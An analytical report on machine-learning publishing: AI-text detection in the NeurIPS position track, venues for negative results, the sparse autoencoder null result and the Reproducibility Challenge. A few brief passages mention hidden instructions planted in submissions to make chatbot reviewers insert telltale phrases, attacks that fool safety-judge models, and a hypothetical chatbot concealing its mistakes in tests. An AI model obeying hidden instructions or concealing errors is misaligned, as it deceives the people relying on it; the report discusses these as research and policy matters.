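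This makes the second row of the decision table the most questionable. The chairs treated an author's other rejected paper as further evidence against a submission. If that author's ordinary prose resembles AI text, the detector would wrongly flag both papers for the same reason, and the second flag is much weaker evidence than it seems.

The chairs classed AI translation as borderline, because the meaning is the author's while most of the English wording is not. If a researcher writes an argument in Portuguese, has AI translate it, and Pangram flags the paper, it has identified the text correctly, but no detector can settle whether the researcher did anything wrong.

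### When text is cheap

The chairs accepted that a careful author could check every line and use AI only to rephrase their own ideas. They defended the rule by arguing that reviewers could not tell this author from one who checked nothing, and so had to do the checking themselves. The chairs thought that burden should fall on authors. They also said that AI prose can be slick but depart from what its authors meant, and that it offers little benefit in a position paper.

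The problem is worse for arguments than for experiments. Somebody normally has to run something to submit an experimental paper, and reviewers can look for missing code or impossible numbers. A position paper can consist entirely of text, so reviewers have to follow it closely to find out whether it contains any reasoning. This may be why the position track attracted so much more AI writing than the Evaluations & Datasets track, where only 2.1% of the 2026 papers examined scored 100% with the default windows. The chairs blamed unspecified features of the position track as well as a general rise in AI use.

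The 301 papers would have needed about 900 reviews, at three per paper. If a review takes three hours, which is a guess, that is about 2,700 hours of work for a track that had struggled to find reviewers the year before.

With hundreds of papers that took minutes to generate, the organisers need some way to decide which ones deserve three people's time. A critic could object that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, so reviewers should judge the paper and not how it was produced. This is a good objection when reviewers have time to read every submission. Even when they don't, a rule about authorship is a crude filter, because it will exclude some good arguments that AI helped to write and still admit badly written papers by humans.

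The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, a smaller meeting held at ICML in July 2026, instead had an organiser read every flagged paper, so none was rejected on a score alone. Submissions had grown from 143 in 2024 to 801. The organisers used Pangram to flag suspicious abstracts and a separate check to flag invented references. They desk-rejected 59 papers, about 7%, and only because the abstract was incomprehensible or the citations were egregiously fabricated.

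They later ran the same version of Pangram on every paper and review. Over 90% of their spotlight papers had fewer than a quarter of their windows flagged, and heavily AI-written papers were accepted much less often than human-written ones. Human judgement therefore filtered out much of what the detector would have caught. This doesn't prove that the AI-written papers were worse, because reviewers may have just disliked the style, but reviewers did complain about spending time on low-effort papers, which is the problem the NeurIPS chairs wanted to avoid.

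Pangram also flagged 17% of the workshop's reviews as entirely AI-written. For 24 heavily AI-written papers that had both AI-written and human reviews, the AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a venue that lets AI write reviews will lose much of its protection against AI-written papers, which supports the NeurIPS track's decision to forbid both AI-written papers and AI-written reviews.

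Enforcing such rules on reviewers also has side effects. *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (The Scientist, 2026) reports that NeurIPS hid instructions in 2026 submissions to make chatbots add telltale phrases to reviews. One reviewer found the hidden text, assumed the authors had planted it and at first flagged the paper for rejection.

TMLR has tried to limit the number of submissions without judging how authors wrote them. After single-author submissions rose 13-fold in a year, it gave each researcher an annual quota. A paper with more co-authors uses less of each author's quota. Someone who submits only solo papers can send two a year, or four if they actively review or edit for the journal. This policy requires no detector or accusations, but it would not stop a thousand people from each submitting one bad paper.

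### The 2026 decisions

NeurIPS was due to announce its decisions on 24 September 2026. It does not appear to have published a list of accepted position papers, the number accepted, the acceptance rate or the outcome of the 123 requests for proof.

Based on the earlier figures, between 668 and 791 papers remained, depending on how many authors supplied convincing proof. That range doesn't account for withdrawals or desk rejections for other reasons. The chairs wanted acceptance rates to be more consistent across tracks. At the main track's 2025 rate of 24.5%, they would have accepted about 160 to 190 papers, roughly four times as many as in the pilot. At the pilot's rate of 8%, they would have accepted 50 to 65.

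## Venues and labels for negative results

Position papers mostly interpret failures that others have reported. A researcher whose own experiment failed needs a venue to publish the experiment itself, and reviewers who can tell whether it was a fair test.

### Why a null result is hard to review

A null result is one where a method that ought to help shows no clear effect. A positive result in a fair comparison shows that at least one version of the method works, but a null result is ambiguous. The idea may be wrong, the code may contain a bug, the settings may be bad, or the test may have been too small to show the benefit. Other researchers should drop the idea only in the first case.

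Reviewers can rarely tell from the text whether a negative result reflects the method itself or a faulty implementation. They don't normally rerun the code, and they can't tell from a table of results whether a bug has weakened the method. Authors can reassure them by showing that the same code reproduces a well-established effect.

Tuning is harder to check. Suppose a method's accuracy follows a bell curve across settings, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of 20 random settings will typically be about 1.9 points above the average, and the best of five about 1.2. If researchers tried 20 settings for the old method and five for the new one, they gave the old method an advantage of about 0.7 points, perhaps without noticing.

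*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a convincing negative result often needs stronger controls than a small improvement does. By its standard, authors should establish why the method failed, under what conditions, and what would have to change for further progress. Negative results would be more useful if they all met this standard, but researchers who have already spent six months on a failed method would have to spend longer on it, and many would rather start something else.

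### A one-point gain and five seeds

The size of the test is the easiest thing to check because it takes only arithmetic. A neural network's starting weights and the order of its training data are set by chance. A random seed fixes both, and researchers repeat the training with several seeds to see how much the results vary.

Suppose a group trains an image classifier with a standard method and with a new one, using five seeds for each. The standard method averages 80.0% accuracy and the new one 80.2%, both with a standard deviation of one percentage point across seeds. The group reports that the new method does not help.

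The standard error of the difference is √(2/5), or 0.63 points. With only ten runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.31 standard errors, or about 1.5 points, in each direction, so the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.7. The table shows what the group could have expected to find with different numbers of seeds, using a two-sided test at the 5% level.

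| Seeds for each method | Smallest gain with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting a one-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 points | 16% |
| 5 | 2.0 points | 29% |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 56% |
| 20 | 0.9 points | 87% |

With five seeds, the group would miss a real one-point gain 71% of the time. They would need 17 seeds for each method, or 34 training runs, to have an 80% chance of finding it. That is practical for a small classifier, but hardly anyone can train a large language model 34 times.

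The group could still publish the smaller claim that the new method probably doesn't raise accuracy by more than 1.7 points on this dataset. With 20 seeds and the same averages, the interval would run from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.8, and they could rule out a one-point gain. But extra seeds would not reveal a bug or bad settings, because every run would share them.

### The "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshops

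The best-known venue for negative results in machine learning is a workshop series called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB). The first workshop took place online at NeurIPS on 12 December 2020, according to *Proceedings on "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" at NeurIPS Workshops* (2020), published by PMLR (Proceedings of Machine Learning Research), a series of conference and workshop volumes. In ICBINB's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better! Workshop* (2020), the organisers described a researcher who has an elegant idea that the literature supports, but finds that the idea still doesn't work after checking the code and derivations. They wanted such researchers to present the idea and explain why it should have worked.

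The theme changes with each workshop. The first was about the gap between theory and practice in probabilistic machine learning. NeurIPS's *I (Still) Can't Believe It's Not Better* describes a second workshop, on "beautiful" ideas that people overlook because they don't produce top scores. The 2023 workshop was about what large general-purpose models still could not do. The organisers later took the series to ICLR, where they covered applied deep learning in 2025 and language models in 2026.

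For 2026, ICBINB asked for four things in each paper: a precisely stated problem, a solution proposed in earlier work, the disappointing outcome with error bars and details of the seeds, and an investigation of why the solution failed, ideally one that found the reason. Authors might, for instance, check whether test data had leaked into training or whether the training objective rewarded the wrong thing. This partly solves the reviewing problem, since an author who can make the failure appear and disappear probably understands it.

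Full papers were limited to four pages, and reviewers did not have to read the appendix, where authors would normally put their settings and extra runs. A reviewer could therefore accept a null result without seeing the evidence that the test was fair. "Tiny papers" of up to two pages did not need all four elements, only a challenge and a description of what happened. The organisers allowed these partly to include newcomers, which is a reasonable aim for a workshop, but two pages are rarely enough to show whether an idea is wrong.

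Reviewers also judged the novelty and significance of a paper's insights, and nominated papers for two prizes, the "Entropic Award" for the most surprising negative result and the "Didactic Award" for the best explained. The workshop's topics included failures of safety training and of "goal preservation", so it was open to narrow safety work.

The workshop is small, with 43 submissions in 2025, according to ICBINB's *reviewer guidelines* (2025), and 14 papers in PMLR's *Proceedings on "I Can't Believe It's Not Better"* (2025). The acceptance rate can't be calculated from these figures because authors could choose whether to be in the proceedings, according to ICBINB's call, *ICLR 2025 workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better*. When the organisers opened the 2026 call, they had not decided whether the workshop would be archival, but they promised authors a non-archival option either way.

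Judged by title under the counting rule, two of the 14 papers in the proceedings of the April 2025 workshop are clearly negative results (one on brain scans, one on surgical tools), three look conventional and nine are unclear. Most of the unclear papers probably report a negative outcome too, since the workshop asked for them. By topic, none of the 14 is clearly on narrow safety, two are on other wide safety topics, ten are on neither and two are unclear.

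*Know Thy Judge* comes closest to narrow safety work. Eiras and colleagues tested the language models that developers use to judge whether another model's output is harmful. They found that a change of style could make these judges miss many more harmful answers, and that deliberate attacks could fool some judges completely. The paper is useful to anyone who relies on such judges to measure safety. It is also fairly close to ordinary robustness research, so a main track might have accepted a longer version.

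Three of the 43 submissions were written by an AI system, as an experiment that ICLR's workshop chairs had approved. Reviewers knew this and could refuse to review such papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reproduces the system's instructions, which named the workshop, described its interest in negative and inconclusive results, and required the system to report its experiments accurately. Sakana AI, which built the system, announced in March 2025 that one of the three papers had scored well enough to be accepted and that the company had withdrawn it as planned. Sakana judged none of the three good enough for ICLR's main conference.

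One paper out of three is little evidence about AI systems, but it suggests a weakness in this kind of venue. A machine can easily produce failed experiments, and most will fail for uninteresting reasons. The main protection is the requirement to explain the failure, but reviewers have only four pages in which to check the explanation.

### Insights from Negative Results in NLP

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have their own workshop, Insights from Negative Results in NLP. It first met at EMNLP in November 2020 and has since moved between the main computational linguistics conferences. The sixth meeting was in May 2025 at NAACL, the field's North American conference. Each volume usually has around 20 papers and appears in the ACL Anthology, the field's permanent online library. A short paper there is archival and easy to find, which gives its authors more formal credit than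 a non-archival workshop paper.

The organisers define negative results broadly, including more than reports that a method was tried and didn't help. They have invited studies showing that part of a published model contributes nothing, that a trivial method does suspiciously well on a benchmark, or that a result depends on the random seed. They have also invited theoretical arguments for why a method should not be expected to work.

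The other kinds are easier to review. If a trivial method matches a sophisticated one on a benchmark, the authors have shown that the trivial method works, and a reviewer doesn't have to wonder whether they tuned it badly, because better tuning could only strengthen the finding. A finding that a result disappears when the seed changes is also easier to review, because the authors need only show the variation. Researchers who can turn a null result into one of these findings would do well to, though many null results don't allow it.

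### Reviewing the plan before the results

Another way to treat null results fairly is to decide whether to accept a paper before anyone knows the outcome. Psychologists and medical researchers had used this practice, called pre-registration, for years before some machine learning researchers tried it. They held their first workshop in 2019 at ICCV, a computer vision conference, and two more at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021.

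At the NeurIPS workshops, authors submitted a short proposal describing their idea and planned experiments, without results. Reviewers judged the proposals, and authors presented the accepted ones at the workshop. They then ran the experiments and wrote up their findings for publication in PMLR. Disappointing results were not grounds for rejecting the final paper if the authors had followed their plan or explained why they departed from it.

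In the image classifier example, a reviewer would have seen that the group expected a gain of about one point and planned to use five seeds. The reviewer could have told the group that five seeds gave only a 29% chance of detecting that gain, and that they should use 17. At an ordinary conference, the group gets this advice after it has used its computing budget, and often with a few days left to respond.

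A third NeurIPS workshop does not appear to have taken place, and none of the large machine learning conferences has adopted the format for its main track. The organisers' reasons for stopping are not public, but the format has clear difficulties. Many machine learning experiments take days, and researchers change their plans after almost every one, so waiting weeks for permission to start would slow them down more than it would slow a clinical trial. They also have to reveal an idea before they have results, when a faster group could still take it. And nobody can easily check that they hadn't already run the experiment.

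These objections are weaker for expensive experiments that a group will run only once. For example, a large study of whether a safety technique still works on bigger models might take a year, and the researchers would benefit from knowing at the start that the result will be published either way. Pre-registration is less suitable for exploratory interpretability work, because researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they find it.

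### Contribution types at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS took a different approach in 2026, adding a label for negative results to its main track as one of its contribution types. It warns authors that the bar for significance and originality is high, as it does for Concept & Feasibility, the type for ideas too large to validate in one paper. NeurIPS tells reviewers to interpret the four criteria on the form as follows.

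| Criterion | Negative Results | Concept & Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Deeper analysis than a report that an experiment disappointed, using careful experiments, conceptual conjectures, proofs or a combination | Strong support from some combination of experiments, analysis and conceptual argument |
| Clarity | As for any paper | As for any paper |
| Significance | Changes how researchers address an important question, or shows that they should address it differently | Could change how people solve an important class of problems or understand machine learning |
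| Originality | Surprising, because it contradicts a popular belief | A highly novel idea that changes how people approach problems or methods |

The guidelines' example of an unoriginal result is that a linear classifier cannot separate two classes with a curved boundary. Authors could prove this very important result rigorously and state it clearly, but readers already know it or would not be surprised by it. A failure to do something that few people want to do does not count as significant. Authors need not propose a remedy, so the NeurIPS standard is easier to meet in that respect than the one in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*.

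NeurIPS gave two papers as examples of its Negative Results type. Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness generally cannot all hold for the same risk score. The new Alignment Journal also seeks impossibility results like this one. Zhang and colleagues (2016) examined why neural networks perform well on data they haven't seen. The usual explanations were that a model is too simple to memorise its training data or that its designers have restricted it, and they showed that neither could account for this performance.

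Both are excellent papers, but they are odd examples for someone with a null result, because neither reports that a promising method failed to help. Zhang and colleagues made their case largely by showing that networks could memorise random labels, which is a positive finding with a negative implication. Their paper won a best paper award at ICLR in 2017, so reviewers could recognise this sort of work without a label. The type would make more room for negative results if NeurIPS used it to accept papers that earlier reviewers would have rejected, but the two examples don't show that it will.

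The Concept & Feasibility type has a different problem, because NeurIPS has described it in two ways. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS calls it a "high-risk, high-reward idea with preliminary results". The reviewer guidelines omit the reference to risk and require strongly supported claims, whereas they allow workshop papers to present ideas that are only partly supported. Reviewers might therefore disagree about whether to forgive thin evidence, depending on which description they follow. Authors can satisfy both descriptions by supporting a modest claim well and choosing experiments that suggest something larger is possible. Christiano, Neyman and Xu would still struggle to do this with their work on heuristic arguments, because they had not yet found the theory they were looking for.

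Neither authors nor reviewers can change a paper's type after submission. Someone with a solid but unglamorous negative result might well do better to choose General and not draw attention to the failure. The General type doesn't carry the warning about a high bar, and the NeurIPS (2026) call for papers encourages in-depth analysis of the limitations of existing methods. A paper that mainly evaluates existing systems could instead go to the Evaluations & Datasets track, where NeurIPS placed one of its own examples, a study with negative findings about AI in health care.

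NeurIPS has not published how many authors chose each contribution type or how many of their papers it accepted. Its October newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026) gives numbers for tutorials and journal papers but none by contribution type. Even if NeurIPS releases these figures, the acceptance rate for the Negative Results type will be a poor measure of how negative results fare in general if authors have been submitting them as General papers. NeurIPS could check this by asking reviewers to mark any paper whose main finding is negative, whatever type its authors chose.

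### The sparse autoencoder report

The Google DeepMind team published its finding on sparse autoencoders on 26 March 2025 as a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether the autoencoders helped with one practical task, detecting harmful intent.

A language model represents a request internally as long lists of numbers. The simplest way to detect harmful intent is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a list by a learned weight, adds the results and flags the request if the total exceeds a threshold. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of a few readable features out of many thousands. The team then trained probes on a small number of these features.

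In the experiments, ordinary probes did almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of request, while probes built from meaningful features could fit the training data but did clearly worse on unfamiliar data. The researchers had good reason to expect the features to help. An ordinary probe may pick up accidental patterns in its training data, such as the typical length of a harmful request, and fail when the requests look different. A probe built from meaningful features ought to be less vulnerable to this.

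The four explanations for a null result all apply here. The team had used autoencoders trained on general text. When they trained others on conversations, the gap closed by about half, so about half of the initial failure was due to how they had built the tool. The rest might be due to the idea itself or to another, uncorrected fault in the autoencoders. They had also tested only one practical task, though it mattered for safety.

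They shifted effort away from the tool and speculated that the field had put too much into it, but they kept it for some purposes, such as finding flaws in datasets. They said explicitly that they were not claiming the tool was useless or that everyone should stop working on it.

The main dispute is over how widely the result applies. The DeepMind task involved harmful intent, a concept researchers already know how to label, so it did not test the discovery of unknown concepts, which Peng, Movva and colleagues consider the tool's strength. This is a fair limit on the finding, but accepting it means giving up one of the original hopes for the tool. The evidence on detection was also mixed. In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic had reported that classifiers built on such features could sometimes match or beat those built on a model's raw activity in a similar task.

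The forum post does not seem to have become a conference paper, but ICML accepted a paper with closely related findings to its main track in 2025. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including two members of the DeepMind team, compared probes on 113 datasets. They chose hard conditions, with scarce data, wrong labels or a shift between training and test data, because they expected the features to help most there. Feature-based probes won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

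ICML also accepted *AxBench* that year, in which Wu, Arora and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders were not competitive with simple methods for detecting concepts or for steering what a model writes. *AxBench* also introduced a new benchmark and a new method, which reviewers could count as conventional contributions.

Main-track reviewers were therefore willing to accept negative results about sparse autoencoders a year before NeurIPS introduced its label. It probably helped that the subject was fashionable and that both papers tested the tool on a large scale. On the forum, Smith and colleagues could describe unfinished experiments, say that they were changing direction, and reach other groups immediately. At NeurIPS, they would have waited until September for a decision.

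The forum post would only partly meet the new NeurIPS criteria. It was highly significant because many groups were working on sparse autoencoders, and its test with conversational data provides some of the deeper analysis that reviewers are supposed to look for. But the other two papers were already online when the post appeared, so a strict reviewer could have questioned its originality on the grounds that the result no longer contradicted a popular belief. Yet the case against sparse autoencoders is much stronger with all three studies than with any one, because a bug or bad settings in one group's experiment would not explain why the others found much the same thing.

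## The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

Few published results are checked as much as those on sparse autoencoders, because repeating an experiment isn't original and a successful repeat surprises nobody. Since 2018, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) has recruited people, many of them students, to repeat experiments.

### From course project to NeurIPS track

Joelle Pineau of McGill University announced the challenge in October 2017 with three colleagues, including Hugo Larochelle, who later co-founded TMLR. It grew out of discussions at *Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, an ICML workshop that Ke, Goyal and colleagues had organised that August. In their call, *ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge*, Pineau's group asked participants to choose a paper submitted to ICLR and try to replicate its experiments. ICLR posts submissions online during review,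 and its timetable let lecturers use the challenge as a final project in autumn courses. Participants posted their reports alongside the official reviews, early enough for ICLR to consider them in its decisions.

The organisers later switched to accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) explains that the NeurIPS 2019 edition began just after the deadline for final versions so that participants could use any code the authors had released. But a failed replication could no longer stop a paper from being accepted.

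From 2019, the organisers published selected reports in ReScience C, an open journal for replications in computational science. Their post *Announcing MLRC 2023* conceded that the journal was not well known in machine learning and that Google Scholar did not index it properly. From 2022, they arranged for authors to present posters at NeurIPS, and on 18 October 2023 TMLR announced that it had become the challenge's partner. Since then, the challenge has only taken reports that TMLR has already accepted. In August 2025, the challenge held its first in-person conference at Princeton University.

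The 2026 edition is an official NeurIPS track, an arrangement that NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes as an experiment. TMLR reviews the papers, and the challenge's committee then checks that they suit the track and chooses which to present as talks or posters. Unlike main-track papers, they do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings, and authors can present them only in Sydney, not in Atlanta or Paris. The track therefore works much like the one for journal papers, except that a replication can enter without the J2C Certification.

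The timetable was tight, given that TMLR has no deadlines. NeurIPS asked authors to declare their interest by 4 June and needed TMLR's decision by 30 September, 118 days later. TMLR's median time to decision for longer papers was 113 days in 2024, so if it hasn't become faster, nearly half of the long papers submitted on 4 June would have missed the cut-off. NeurIPS planned to tell authors the outcome on 7 October.

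### Who takes part

The table gives the available figures for the first six editions. "Claimed" means that a team said it would work on the paper.

| Edition | Papers claimed | Reports submitted | Reports accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 123 | – | – |
| ICLR 2019 | 90 | 26 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 173 | 84 | – |
| 2020 | – | – | 23 |
| 2021 | – | 102 | – |
| 2022 | – | 74 | 45 |

Many teams that claimed a paper to reproduce never submitted a report. The acceptance rate for reports rose from 15% at ICLR 2019 to 61% in 2022. *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022* (Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues, 2023) attributes the large number accepted to better reports and methods.

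The partnership with TMLR may have reduced the number of published replications. TMLR awarded 22 Reproducibility Certifications in 2024, according to Cho and colleagues. Even if all of them went to challenge papers, that is about half the number of reports accepted in the 2022 edition. The actual drop could be smaller, because some replications may have appeared in TMLR without the certification.

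Most participants in the 2022 edition were students on machine learning courses. One of the most successful courses is the University of Amsterdam's on fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency in AI, which produced nine of the 23 reports accepted in the 2020 edition. About 150 master's students take it each year. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues, 2021) describes the course. Groups of three or four spend a month full-time re-implementing a paper from a leading conference, or extending it if its code is already available. Staff select 10 to 15 papers in advance, each with at least one public dataset and experiments that fit on a single GPU.

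These numbers work out to roughly three to five Amsterdam groups per paper. Pineau and Sinha (2019) report in *Machine Learning Reproducibility* that duplication also occurred at NeurIPS 2019, where five teams claimed *Making AI Forget You*, a paper about deleting people's data from trained models. The organisers tried to reduce duplication by having teams register their plans, but gave this up because it was too hard to manage. A second report on the same paper can still expose a mistake in the first.

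Sorting papers by kind with the counting rule is of little use for a venue that publishes replications, but the rule can also sort them by topic. The organisers named all four reports accepted at ICLR 2019 (in a list dated May 2019) and five that won awards in the 2022 edition (July 2023). Judged by title, all nine are replications. Seven are on neither narrow nor wide safety, and it is unclear whether the other two count as either. One is about explaining the output of networks that process graphs, and the other is about "grokking", where a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data. The Amsterdam reports probably include more wide-safety work, since fairness and privacy are on the syllabus.

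### Four kinds of repetition

A team can repeat an experiment exactly or change something to see whether the result still holds. Pineau and colleagues classify results by whether they hold when the data or the analysis changes.

| | Same data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Same analysis | Reproducible | Replicable |
| Different analysis, such as rewritten code | Robust | Generalisable |

Suppose a bug lets an image classifier train on its test images, so its accuracy looks too high. Rerunning the code will give the same inflated figure, and accuracy on new images will be inflated too, because the bug will also leak those into training. A team that writes its own code from the paper's description will probably get a lower figure and start looking for the reason. But if it uses only the original images, it still won't know whether the method works on others.

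Even the organisers have used these terms inconsistently. *ICLR Reproducibility Challenge 2019* (Pineau, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) used "replicability" to mean rewriting a method from its description, whereas the 2023 announcement used it to mean running the authors' code. A claim that a paper "replicated" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the team repeated.

By 2023 more than 90% of papers came with code, according to the organisers. This made exact repetition much easier, and many teams submitted reports after only running the code and comparing the numbers. The organisers now prefer reports that use the code to try other settings, remove parts of the method or test it on new data.

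### Making and judging a report

A team starts by identifying the paper's central claims. Since 2020 the organisers have provided a summary template to keep teams focused on those claims. The common format also makes reports easier to compare, which is why *Laying foundations to quantify the "Effort of Reproducibility"* (2023) used 70 reports from the 2020 and 2021 editions to study how much work a replication takes.

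The ML Reproducibility Challenge lets teams use as much of the original code as they like and strongly recommends contacting the authors about unclear details. The authors' help may matter a lot. Pineau and colleagues cite an earlier study by Raff, in which 85% of results were reproducible when the authors helped but only 4% when they didn't reply. Authors who knew that their results would hold up may have been more willing to help, so the figures don't show how much difference the help made. If a result can be reproduced only with private advice, the published paper is missing something important.

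A team that can't afford the main experiment can repeat the baseline, the older method that the new one is supposed to beat. Researchers sometimes implement baselines badly or tune them less carefully than their own method. If the team gets a much better baseline score than the paper reported, it can undermine the claimed improvement without running the new method.

TMLR's reviewers then judge whether the evidence supports the report's claims and whether the report would interest some readers. They have to understand the original paper as well as the report, and the organisers estimated that this takes twice as long as an ordinary conference review. When the organisers ran the reviews themselves, they gave each reviewer at most two reports and still received many unhelpful reviews.

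The 2026 track requires TMLR's Reproducibility Certification, which the journal also gives to papers that aren't replications. In May and June 2026, certified papers included three whose titles don't suggest a replication: a survey of robotics models, a paper on planting a backdoor in an image model, and a study of what helps AI systems plan physical actions.

### Five claims about visual bias

The replication of B2T in the TMLR sample shows how much detail a good report can add. Kim and colleagues (2024) designed B2T to find biases in image classifiers by describing the classifiers' mistakes in words. Suppose a classifier meant to tell waterbirds from land birds often gets ducks wrong. B2T extracts keywords from captions of the misclassified photographs. If "forest" is a prominent keyword, the classifier may have learned to judge birds by their background, and its developers could add more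 photographs of ducks among trees to the training data.

Asma El Kayouhi and colleagues tested five claims from the original paper, using the published code and their own re-implementations. Their abstract, which TMLR circulated in October 2025, reports the results.

| Claim about B2T | Result |
|---|---|
| It can identify whether a word represents a bias | Confirmed |
| It can extract such words from captions of misclassified images | Confirmed |
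| It outperforms other tools for discovering biases | Confirmed |
| Its keywords can improve the prompts given to CLIP, a model that matches images with text | Partly confirmed |
| It can identify labelling errors in a dataset | Rejected |

When the team tested the last claim, it found no relevant labelling errors. The claim is still plausible in principle, because if photographs labelled "wolf" keep getting captions about dogs, the labels may be wrong and the classifier right. A failed search is also weaker evidence than a demonstrated mistake in the original paper, since other settings might have turned up more labelling errors. But anyone planning to clean a dataset with B2T now has good reason to test it first. Its main use, finding biases, looks more secure than before.

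The team also made the code more efficient and tried B2T on a new dataset, so the project went beyond repeating the original analysis, as the organisers want. The paper is also a wide-safety paper, because undetected biases can lead a classifier to treat some groups of people unfairly.

### How much holds up

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) was separate from the challenge. It covered 255 papers that Raff had tried to re-implement without first looking at the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims, and 63.5% of the papers met that threshold. He was lenient about large speedups, so a claim that a method was 700 times faster counted as confirmed if he found it 300 times faster.

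*CORE-Bench* (2024), a paper on testing whether AI agents can reproduce published research, counts reports from the challenge's 2022 edition. Of 28 reports on papers with fully available code and data, 18 (64%) reproduced the paper fully and 10 only partially. The standard for matching numbers was stricter than Raff's. One paper failed because the replication's best accuracy was far from the original figure, even though the team had confirmed the hypothesis.

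The near match between the two percentages is probably a coincidence. Raff chose papers that interested him, while the challenge's teams tended to choose papers that took little compute to run. Even if the 28 reports covered a random sample of papers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 79%. We can't infer from either study what share of machine learning papers could be reproduced.

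Whether a paper passes or fails also depends heavily on the rule used. Under Raff's rule, B2T fails if only the three fully confirmed claims count (60%) but passes if the partly confirmed one counts too (80%). Since the first edition, the organisers have told participants not to give a simple pass or fail, and Pineau and colleagues found that most reports could not sensibly be reduced to a score. Adding up individual claims across all the reports would be more informative, but nobody seems to have done this.

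### Large models and closed models

Few student groups can repeat an experiment on a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable systems of its time. The organisers have tried to help with computing credits. In 2018, students could get about $50 each from Google, and their lecturers could ask for up to $1,000 per student. For the 2022 edition, the data-science site Kaggle provided credits worth $500,000 as prizes for outstanding papers and reviewers. Because teams receive prizes only after finishing a replication, they can use the credits for their next project but not to pay for the winning one.

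Pineau and colleagues answered more optimistically that other groups had reproduced AlphaGo, a Go-playing system, and the language model BERT within months of their release. But such reproductions require another well-funded group that wants to build the same system. These groups may have less reason to repeat an expensive safety experiment, particularly if it doesn't help them build anything.

AI agents could make replication cheaper. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and AlphaXiv began a separate effort to reproduce the major claims of every ICML 2026 paper. In Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the organisers told coding agents to work through each paper claim by claim and log their results, which an automated judge then checked. Hugging Face offered $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who applied. That is at most $15,000,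 or just over $2 for each of the 6,767 papers ICML accepted. That amount may be enough to find missing code or broken instructions in many papers, but not to retrain a large model.

Results on closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, are even harder to reproduce. Suppose researchers report that a commercial chatbot concealed its mistakes in 30% of tests, and a year later another group sends the same prompts and gets 10%. The original researchers may have made an error, or the company may have changed the model. If the company has withdrawn the model, the second group can't run the test at all.

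The organisers have only partial answers to this. For 2026 they restricted the challenge to papers published since 2025, which leaves less time for a model to change, and they invited studies of how reproducible AI systems and agents are. They also recommend that authors archive their code permanently, but archived code is of limited use without the model it was written for. A team could test whether other chatbots also conceal their mistakes, but if those chatbots don't, the original finding may still have been correct.

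Interpretability research on small, openly available models avoids most of these problems. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on how language models work internally, has set up a reproducibility challenge for 2026, partly inspired by MLRC. The organizers ask participants to compare published results with random and trivial baselines, and to test whether the results hold for other datasets and languages.

### Credit for checking other people's work

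Soumith Chintala, who founded the machine learning software PyTorch, titled his keynote at the Princeton conference "Reproducibility Is a Heroic Act: Not Efficient, Not Legal, Not Credited", according to the programme for the ML Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2025*. The organisers agree about the lack of credit, and NeurIPS presents the moves from ReScience C to TMLR and then to an official track as attempts to fix it. A researcher can now list a replication as a journal paper with a NeurIPS talk or poster, though not as a conference publication.

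In return for more credit, the organisers have asked for more ambitious work. In 2023 they discouraged simple reproductions because they said these did not give the community enough value, and they preferred studies that covered several papers or went beyond the original results. They described such additions as part of a report's novelty. This pushes replications towards ordinary research and leaves less room for a student who has carefully confirmed one paper's results and found nothing else.

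The 2026 call is more welcoming, as it explicitly includes rigorous confirmations, and the organisers say that failures to reproduce a result are just as valuable. But authors must first have their paper accepted by TMLR, and a plain rerun may not meet its interest requirement. The challenge still has room for work that the NeurIPS main track would reject, since even that track's new Negative Results type requires a surprising finding. Replications are central to what the challenge publishes, but the career benefit to their authors is still its weakest point.

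Pineau and colleagues argue that researchers demand much more evidence to give up an old finding than to accept a new positive one, and that it may take failed replications by several teams to change their minds. If so, the organisers may be wrong to discourage several groups from working on the same paper, at least when the first group has failed to reproduce it.

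## The ICLR blogpost track

A paper that clearly explains an existing method, or points out that three methods are the same, may have no new result, whereas a replication at least produces new measurements. Main-track reviewers therefore have little reason to accept such a paper. Distill, an online journal, tried to provide a venue for this work from 2017 to 2021. ICLR has run a simpler venue, its blogpost track, since 2022.

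### Distill

According to Wikipedia's *Distill (journal)*, Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research set up Distill in March 2017. Its articles were web pages, often with diagrams that readers could manipulate. Distill (2018) reported over a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper, though it had published only 12 papers. The editors wanted explanations and visualisations to count as primary academic publications, so they turned away articles too similar to work published elsewhere.

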